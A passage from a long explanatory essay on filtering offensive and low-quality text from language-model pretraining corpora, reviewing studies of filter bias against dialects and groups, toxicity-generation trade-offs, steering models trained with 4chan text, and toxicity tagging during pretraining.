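All three guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often. Among the filters, only C4's word list shows a large difference in that direction, so the paper overgeneralizes when it claims that both filters and guardrails over-flag these groups.

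The regional gaps are wider. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% may come from a batch of very similar pages, perhaps sexual advertising, rather than from how people generally write about Guatemala or Panama.

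The audit's percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They show how often each filter flagged those sentences, but not how likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be removed from a corpus. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 100 sentences about the first group, 50 of them through the word list, and 40 about the second, 30 of them through the list. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 75% for the second, yet it removes 5% of all sentences about the first group and only 3% of those about the second.

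The audit also checked for harm that the filters had missed. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. About two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. MD-Judge is more relevant here, because three quarters of its flags (2,948 sentences) concerned toxicity or how groups were represented. But a guardrail's flag is weak evidence of harm, because the two students who read 500 sentences for the audit would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

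They would have kept nearly as much of what the filters flagged (88.5%), most often because it gave practical information (76 sentences), expressed political viewpoints (54) or represented a group (37). One sentence they would have kept describes a fictional drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The sample was weighted towards disputed sentences, and the students' kappa was only 0.46. Some of what they would have kept is also not obviously worth having. They recommended keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because deleting it would make sex workers less visible, but removing the advertisement for webcam shows because it objectified them. A quality filter might drop both for being advertisements, without anyone having to judge whether they were harmful.

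### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles its chosen sources, so it can favour people who write like those sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* using American high school newspapers, which suit the purpose because the writers are all students and the location of each school is known.

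The team rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. They scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and compared average scores with census data for 968 of them. Each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a newspaper's average score, with the other factors held constant:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a university degree
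- a doubling of local home values
- a school four times as large

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The model predicts that a school of 250 students in a fully rural county, where the typical home costs $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees, would score about 13 points lower than a school of 2,000 in a fully urban county, where the typical home costs $400,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Location accounts for 6.9 points of the gap, education for 2.7, home values for 2.0 and size for 1.8. GPT-3's developers used the scores to set the odds of keeping a page, so a lower average would mean the filter keeps fewer of the rural school's articles but doesn't remove them all. However, the measured features explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural papers outscore urban ones.

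Subject matter affected scores much more than location did. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Wealth might therefore affect scores partly through what students choose to write about, or through teachers who train them to write like professional reporters.

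A curator might accept these preferences if the scores tracked something valuable, which Gururangan and colleagues tested in three ways. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources received similar scores. Scores for essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended much more on the assigned topic. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than ordinary fan fiction. The filter is best described as a detector of prose that looks like news or an encyclopedia.

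In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with adults. They collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner, and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and country. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they used a classifier like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of theirs and estate agents 23%. When they kept only the top 10%, news correspondents kept 38% and game developers 37%. If occupation made no difference, each figure would be about 10%. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower overall.

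Some of this filtering may be justified by the text itself. A home inspector's site, for instance, may consist mainly of a price list and a telephone number, which a model can learn little from. The filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The simple rules used for Gopher, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

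Filters meant only to select English also had uneven effects. One popular language classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were bilingual, and the classifier misclassified others because of the names of people and places in them.

Newer quality classifiers score educational value instead of likeness to Wikipedia, but style still affects the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), researchers rephrased 100,000 documents to sound like Wikipedia. The average score from the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used English corpus, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. FineWeb-Edu keeps only documents that score at least 3, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that this rule removes about 92% of the original text. According to Deas and colleagues, African American English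 makes up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, the corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Some decline was to be expected because few educational pages are written in dialect, but the remaining share is less than one document in 100,000.

The same researchers ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in both dialects, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text. Quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters for queer slang too. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that a model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences scored low for quality, but the sentences' toxicity scores made no significant difference.

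### Arguments for filtering anyway

One reply to these findings is that they mostly show problems with word lists and that curators can use better filters. The benchmark supports this, since Dolma's classifier removed at most 0.9% of the mentions of any group and Perspective 0.13%, against up to 4.2% for C4's list. In relative terms, though, Dolma's classifier was more uneven than the list, removing mentions of Western women three times as often as those of Western men. It did less damage because it removed so little. But a filter can also remove little because it misses most offensive text, and the benchmark did not measure how much each filter missed.

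Classifiers can also repeat the dialect bias in their training labels. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, used a popular classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, and the dialect labels came from the same model that Dodge and colleagues used, though that model works better on tweets. The median score for the African American English tweets was only about 0.05, so a filter with a high threshold would keep most of them. The classifier would still flag more of them than of the others at any threshold between the two extremes. A curator can test a classifier on different dialects of English before filtering, as Dolma's developers did with their toxicity classifier.

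A stronger reply is that leaving text unfiltered also harms people, often the same ones that filtering harms. In a study by Deas and colleagues, three annotators judged 28.9% of C4 texts with features of African American English inappropriate for a model to produce and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both figures were higher in the version of C4 made without the word list, so the list had removed much text that speakers of the dialect might also have wanted gone. The annotators rarely agreed on which texts these were (kappas of 0.19 and −0.02), so the percentages are better read as a sign of widespread unease than as a count of bad documents.

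The annotators also thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Most of those seemed to have no human author, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Restoring everything that a filter removed would restore the imitations too.

Word lists do little to remove prejudice expressed in polite words. Even after C4 had been filtered with such a list, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent from Al Jazeera articles. A curator concerned about how a corpus portrays Arabs could do more by changing its mix of sources than by adding words to the list.

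Changing the sources would also do more than changing the filters to add missing dialects. Switching off C4's blocklist would raise African American English to only 0.11% of documents, and many of those are misclassified. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that language models still perform worse on the dialect than on standard American English, although filtering is only one possible cause. Most filters tested by Deas and colleagues scored transcripts of ordinary conversation in African American English higher than tweets or rap lyrics. Such transcripts would therefore often survive filtering, but few of them are on the web.

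## What changes in a model when offensive text is removed?

Researchers measure the effect of removing offensive text by training one model on a full corpus and another on a filtered copy, because the number of documents a filter deletes doesn't show how the model will behave. They may compare how often each model produces offensive text (toxic generation) or how well it recognises offensive text written by people (toxicity identification). They also check whether the model trained on the filtered copy is worse at ordinary tasks, such as answering questions.

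### Toxic replies to harmless openings

Much of this work uses a test from *RealToxicityPrompts*, in which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages recommended on Reddit and used the first half of each as a prompt. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective API scores the continuations. The usual measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

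GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which was far larger, did about the same. The 48% figure is consistent with a much lower rate of toxicity per continuation. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would produce it, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average was probably somewhat higher.

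Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic. To test whether such text affects output, they trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic web pages. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of harmless prompts. Further training on non-toxic pages cut that share to 23%, and training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords in the original model's output lowered it only to 43%.

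The prompt also affects whether a model produces toxic text. A model called CTRL, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, still gave at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless prompts. Some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text were innocuous phrases ending in "full of" or containing an opening quotation mark.

### What the early remedies cost

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, and the others steered or selected its output. They then measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. When perplexity doubles, the model gives the actual text about half as much probability per token.

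One steering method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When tweets with the same content were compared in two dialects, the untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the White-aligned English ones. Under the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high, though few developers would use a setting that extreme. The gap widened with the strength of the treatment for all the methods that changed the model's predictions.

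None of this involved removing text from GPT-2's original corpus. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did filter a training corpus. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, from which the word list had already removed many pages, and used Perspective to filter it further. The two right-hand columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

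| Training corpus | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| C4, with a filter on the output | 100% | 31% | 5% |

In the last row, the model trained on all of C4 generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked one it labeled harmless. This method worked better than deleting 78% of the corpus.

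The strictest corpus filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Loss rose by 0.90 on the most toxic documents, which means the model gave each actual token about 59% less probability on average. That was roughly the filter's purpose, but loss also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which means about 16% less probability per token. Overall, the model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

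The filter's bias passed into the model, whose predictions worsened more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about actresses. Filtering also worsened its predictions more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets.

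Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the finished models, so a model could have improved its score by avoiding text that Perspective rates as toxic, even if it was harmless. They checked this with human raters, who agreed that the treated models were less toxic on average. But when the treatment was strong, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model. Lowering the score further might therefore have removed more mentions of gay people without making the output less offensive.

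### After post-training

The models in these studies only continued text. Most people now use models that have also had post-training, which greatly changes how much toxic text they produce. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The pretrained version produced toxic text for 21.7% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 4.7% for the version trained to follow instructions. For toxic prompts, the share fell only from 99.5% to 79.3%. These figures can't be compared with GPT-2's because the prompts come from a different collection.

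*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) argues that post-training is a superficial remedy, because a model keeps what it learned in pretraining and a determined user can bring it out. Developers can also combine filtering with post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering the corpus, training a second copy of the pretrained model on safety data, and then merging what that copy learned with the abilities of the main model. A curator therefore needs to know what filtering adds for a model that will have post-training anyway, and what it removes that post-training can't restore.

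### Five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what filtering takes away. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some to test the effects of a corpus's age or mix of sources and others to test filters. They tested the filters on two corpora, C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, research papers, code and other material.

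To measure toxicity identification, the researchers trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or prejudiced text. They then calculated how reliably it ranked an offensive example above a harmless one. The question-answering score covers up to 30 sets of questions on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. These are the results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus:

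| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Scores *below* 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

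The mildest filter barely hurt the model's performance but did not reduce toxic generation. The strictest one halved toxic generation and made the model slightly worse at everything else. That might look like a good trade-off to a company that wants a polite assistant.

Filtering looks worse for anyone building a tool for moderators, because the harm varied widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. At a threshold of 0.3, the score on a test of subtle prejudice dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest set of examples, which people had written to fool hate-speech detectors, it dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. The same threshold did less harm on the Pile, where average identification fell by 2.7%, but it also cut toxic generation by only 31.1%.

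Surprisingly, when Longpre and colleagues removed the *least* toxic documents (the last row of the table), the model became better at both answering questions and recognising hate speech, though it also produced more toxic text. Documents with such low scores may include a lot of bland filler like the invented flight advertisement, in which case the model lost little by not training on them.

The small differences in the table call for caution because the researchers did not repeat their training runs, which are expensive. The paper gives two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4, including 91.2 and 93.1 on the same identification test. If two models trained on unfiltered data can differ by almost two points on a single test, an average change of +0.2 means very little. The steady decline from one threshold to the next is better evidence than any single row.

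Thresholds are also hard to compare between studies. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4 at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% at 0.3, although the higher threshold should have removed less. The two teams started from different versions of C4 and used Perspective in different years. Welbl and colleagues also counted documents, whereas Longpre and colleagues seem to have counted tokens. When Longpre and colleagues applied C4's word list, 78.6% of the data remained, which is close to the share of tokens that survived the list in the C4 audit.

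Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to teach a model to identify toxic text, and use later methods to control whether it generates such text. This advice depends on how well the later methods work. Judging by Mistral 7B, they work much better for ordinary prompts than for hostile ones.

### Well-written offensive text

A filter for badly written text cannot be relied on to remove offensive text as well. Longpre and colleagues found that, in both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Profanity and sexual content were about as common in high-quality documents as in low-quality ones.

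Books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but they also scored high for quality. Novels are carefully edited, and their characters swear, fight and have sex. When researchers left books out of the Pile, which removed 7% of the data, toxic generation fell by 6.2%. Performance fell by 1.3% on identifying toxic text and by 2.7% on question answering. Leaving out Wikipedia, which makes up 2% of the Pile and contains very little offensive text, raised toxic generation by 4.2%.

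Filtering for quality had nearly the opposite effect to filtering for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that Google had built to favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the 27% of C4 that the classifier scored worst improved question answering and toxicity identification by 1.2% each, but raised toxic generation by 11.1%. Toxic generation also rose at the other three thresholds they tried.

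The size of that increase is doubtful. The 11.1% is an average over three tests, and most of it comes from one that uses prompts naming a gender, race or religion. On that test, the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, each with a margin of error of about 0.6 or 0.7 points. In the toxicity experiments, a model trained on all of C4 had scored 3.9% on the same test. Toxic generation also rose by 9.7% when the researchers removed the best text instead of the worst. Because both removals raised it by similar amounts, the unfiltered model used for comparison may have scored low by chance. The safer conclusion is that quality filtering did not appear to reduce toxic generation, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such filters tend to keep flagged sentences.

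### Is the missing text to blame?

A stricter filter leaves a smaller corpus, so the filtered models may have answered questions worse because they were trained on fewer facts, rather than because the removed documents were toxic. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They list the same training length for all the large models, which works out at about 185 billion tokens. A model with a smaller corpus therefore probably got just as much practice but met the same documents more often. What it lacked was variety. Some of their other experiments help to show how much that matters:

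| What they removed | Share of the corpus | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text, from C4 | 27% | +1.2 |
| Toxic text, from C4 | 24% | −2.0 |
| Code and mathematics, from the Pile | 19% | −0.1 |
| Books, from the Pile | 7% | −2.7 |

The amount of text removed is a poor predictor of how much a model gets worse. Removing nearly a fifth of the Pile made no real difference when the removed text was code, so the smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain the decline after toxicity filtering.

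That still doesn't show that models need insults to answer questions. Toxic documents in C4 were also 2.5 times as long as the average document, and better written. A filter that removes them also removes long articles about crime, war and sex, and a model may do worse because it lost those articles, not because it lost the abuse. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a control in which they remove the same amount of harmless text, ideally of similar length and on similar subjects.

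### A control on a small corpus

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran a simple version of that control in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. A BabyLM is a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person has encountered by age 13. The corpus includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but classifiers still flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and agreed with the classifiers about the vast majority.

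They measured stereotyping, not toxic generation. Their tests offer a model two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and record which version the model finds more probable. A score of 50 means that it chooses the stereotype half the time and so has no overall preference. They trained models on three altered versions of the corpus:

| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Grasp of language |
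|---|---|---|
| Dropped every toxic sentence | Fell significantly | Slightly worse |
| Dropped as many non-toxic sentences | Did not fall as much | Worse by the same amount |
| Had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely | Fell surprisingly little | Slightly better |

The second row makes this study useful. Removing 3% of the corpus hurt the model equally whichever sentences were removed, but only removing toxic ones produced the full reduction in bias. The researchers plot these changes as curves without stating their size, so it isn't clear how much a curator would gain.

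The control also does not rule out that stereotyping falls because the model has seen fewer mentions of social groups. Hateful sentences presumably mention these groups more often than random sentences do, so deleting them removes many mentions. A model trained on less text about a group may show less stereotyping because it has fewer associations of any kind with that group. Trhlik and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared finished models. Models with a better grasp of language tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLMs and 0.75 among 16 standard models. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups.

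The result for rewriting fits this explanation, since rewriting keeps the mentions. Another explanation, suggested by the researchers, is that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. A simpler possibility is that the rewrites kept the stereotypes, which the tests measure, because the instructions told the model to make each sentence inoffensive "without changing its meaning". A faithful rewrite of "Those filthy tarvos could never be doctors" would drop the slur but still resemble the essay's sentence about the Tarvish lacking the temperament for medicine.

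There is limited evidence that results from such small models carry over to larger ones. Trhlik and colleagues applied the same set of bias-reducing methods to their BabyLM and to BERT, which was trained on about 30 times as much text. The changes in the two models had a correlation of 0.98. That is encouraging, but the correlation was calculated with the weighting of bias and performance that makes the match look closest. The methods also altered models after training, whereas the toxicity experiment altered the corpus. BERT, from 2018, is also tiny by current standards. Both models fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, so they can't be used to study toxic generation. The researchers regard BabyLMs as a way to find promising ideas with less computation, since each experiment takes about 30 hours of processor time instead of 500, and say that the results must be confirmed on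 larger models.

### Evidence from newer experiments

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence about scale, but they changed more than a toxicity filter or studied a different kind of text. Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on which attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary model. But they combined filtering with rewritten documents, examples of refusals and warning tags, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement.

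*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the influence of the most toxic tokens during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models. A much smaller model can make the estimates, which reduces the computation needed. A method like this might weaken the effect of the quoted insult in the invented court judgment and leave the rest of the forty pages alone.

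The clearest result on model size concerns medical text, which Rathi and Radford (2026) removed from pretraining data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The filter became more effective as models grew. When individual tokens were filtered, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine. If toxicity behaved like medical knowledge, filters would have a larger effect on today's large models than the older studies suggest.

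Removing offensive text may not make a model less toxic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text about biological threats gave models lasting protection against learning that knowledge, whereas filtering toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. Its tentative explanation is that dangerous biology requires precise facts, while toxicity is a tendency that requires hardly any. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) even found that, once researchers had steered their output, models trained on some posts from the forum 4chan were less toxic than models trained without them.

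The distinction between facts and tendencies would explain much of the earlier evidence. A model can learn "go home", "filthy" and the name of a people from inoffensive text, then combine them into abuse when a prompt is hostile. This may be why, even with the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried, the model produced a toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts. Recognising abuse, however, often takes specific knowledge. If a filter removes every page containing the slur "tarvo", the model cannot learn from its training data that the word is a slur.

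## Can a model learn from offensive text without repeating it?

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to recognise insults by learning to write them, and filtering offensive text out of the training data prevents both. Researchers have looked for ways to train a model to recognise offensive text without repeating it. One bold approach is to add offensive text to the training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by a team at Harvard University, proposes that a model is easier to correct after pretraining if it has seen plenty of abusive text.

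### Concepts that share a direction

A language model turns each token it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as toxicity. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to continue a text with an insult, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely.

A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in. In ordinary space, only three directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a fourth has to lean towards at least one of them. The Harvard team measures how far a concept leans with a quantity it calls entanglement:

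entanglement of a concept = the largest cosine, ignoring minus signs, between its direction and that of any other concept

Entanglement is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have a cosine of 0.8. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from medicine, and the model may misinterpret a sentence about surgery. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is 2 units.

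The team hypothesizes that a model overlays a rare concept on more common ones instead of giving it a separate direction. To test this, they trained a tiny four-dimensional model on 12 artificial patterns. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.43 or more, regardless of training. Common patterns had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Rare patterns started higher and dropped towards 0.8 as the team added more examples of them.

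### Adding 4chan posts to C4

If toxicity is a rare concept in a filtered corpus, adding toxic text should give it a clearer direction. To test this, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of clean text from C4 and toxic text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the corpora grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

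Training on 4chan posts did little harm to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The models also became steadily better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose.

The team then examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using only the activations of one part of a model. They probed the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained only on C4, and more heads reached high accuracy. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because a more accurate probe doesn't prove that toxicity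 has become less entangled with other concepts.

The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list also contains "Jew" and "Jews". Those words often appear in abuse on 4chan, but a model that moves away from them may avoid mentioning Jewish people at all. Filters make the same mistake with the word "gay".

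### Steering

The team's main way of correcting the models is steering, which changes activations while a model is writing and leaves its parameters alone. The researchers choose the 30 attention heads whose probes are most accurate. Each time the model is about to pick a token, software shifts those heads away from toxicity. In simplified form:

new activation = old activation − strength × toxicity direction

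The researchers tried weak, medium and strong steering. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of statements about 13 groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The toxicity figures below are Perspective scores on a 0–100 scale. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much steering damages the models' language ability.

| Model | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
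|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, its Toxigen score drops to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the C4 model, and the two have almost the same loss. Toxicity after steering is lowest when 4chan text makes up 10% of the training data. It rises at higher proportions but stays below that of the C4 model.

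Other corrections also worked better on the 4chan model, but by very different amounts. A prompt asking for respectful output lowered its Toxigen score from 49.50 to 29.07, and the C4 model's from 41.40 to 32.12. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers: the C4 model scored 39.27 and the 4chan model 37.62. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, left the C4 model at 38.86 and the 4chan model at 27.45. On RealToxicityPrompts, the gap after DPO was wider, with the C4 model at 29.67 and the 4chan model at 13.02, and the 4chan model's loss was only 0.02 higher.

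The DPO result may matter more than the steering results, although it gets less attention in the paper. DPO is a form of preference training, which developers already use, and it changes the model's parameters. Steering works only while someone applies it. Anyone who downloads the model trained on 4chan posts and runs it without steering gets a more toxic model than if the curators had left those posts out.

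### Comparing models at the same loss

Weak steering does not affect the two models equally, so it is fairer to compare them at similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering brings the 4chan model's toxicity score to 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brings the C4 model's to 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. The two models are therefore about equally toxic at similar loss, and the advantage nearly disappears.

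The 4chan model keeps some of its advantage under lighter steering. At a loss of 2.65, it scores 20.09 (lower is better), while the C4 model would score about 24, based on linear interpolation between its weak and medium steering results. On Toxigen, the 4chan model keeps a large lead even at the higher losses, scoring 8.19 against the C4 model's 19.82. However, the team trained its probes on Toxigen statements, so if the steering directions came from those probes, steering should look best on this test.

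The most striking toxicity figure in the table, 2.63, comes with a loss of 3.23. At that steering strength, the model assigns each actual token about 46% less probability on average than it does without steering. Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from poorer sentences.

Another reason for caution is that Perspective scored all the output, and human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues often disagreed with it about text from models heavily treated to reduce toxicity. The comparison is also between C4 and C4 plus a forum, so it doesn't test the effect of restoring the pages that C4's word list removed. The researchers also didn't train another model on C4 plus an equal amount of polite forum chat, which would have shown whether the benefit came from toxicity or from conversation.

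Scale is the hardest problem. Ten per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be almost 600 billion tokens, more than all the code in it. A large model may need a certain number of examples of abuse rather than a certain share, in which case an ordinary crawl might already contain enough. An experiment with one size of model can't settle that, and the team says developers should find the right amount by testing. The results are a poor guide to how much 4chan to add, but they do undermine the assumption that a cleaner corpus always produces a politer finished model, and they fit Longpre and colleagues' advice to leave control of toxic output to later methods.

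### Tagging offensive text

A curator can also leave offensive text in place and label it for the model. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more. In one version, MEDA, they put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of most of these samples and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of half of those that scored below 0.1. In the other, INST, the tag is a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". Both versions leave some samples untagged so that the model also learns to work without a tag.

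The developer puts the non-toxic tag before the prompt to get polite output. With INST, this reduced by 61% the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25, averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering out the toxic 4% of samples reduced it by only 17%. The comparison was fairer than most because Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the deleted samples with non-toxic ones, so every model trained on the same amount of text. The tagged models did as well as untagged ones on general tests and slightly better at detecting bias.

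The benefit, however, depends on using the tag. Without it, the improvement from INST was 54 percentage points smaller, which leaves very little. The Harvard team also found a smaller benefit when it ran its own comparison. INST cut the average score on Toxigen from 41.40 to 18.99, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.15 to 30.09, and loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73. The two teams used different measures and different text. If the Harvard team tagged only C4, the tags had little toxic text to mark.

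A tag on 2,000 tokens is crude, since one label would cover several pages of the court judgment. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tagged single sentences instead. Their method, conditional training, scores each sentence with Detoxify and puts a special marker in front of it, meaning roughly "good" or "bad". The finished model starts from the "good" marker when it generates text. In a 124-million-parameter model, the average toxicity of unprompted text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

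Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering, with penalising the model for predicting toxic sentences, and with two methods that give better sentences more weight. Conditional training offered the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. It also worked much better when used from the start of pretraining than when used to correct an ordinary pretrained model. However, the model they tested was far smaller than any in commercial use, and they used the same classifier to mark the training text and to score the output.

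Tagging keeps wrongly flagged text in the corpus, but the classifier's mistakes still affect the output. Detoxify would probably mark the greeting between Tarvish friends as bad. The model would then learn how the friends talk but avoid talking that way whenever it starts from the "good" marker. That would suit a chatbot for Tarvish users less than a tool for moderators, which only has to understand the greeting. The model can also still write abuse, and anyone who can choose the marker can ask for it.

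### Reading a word without learning to write it

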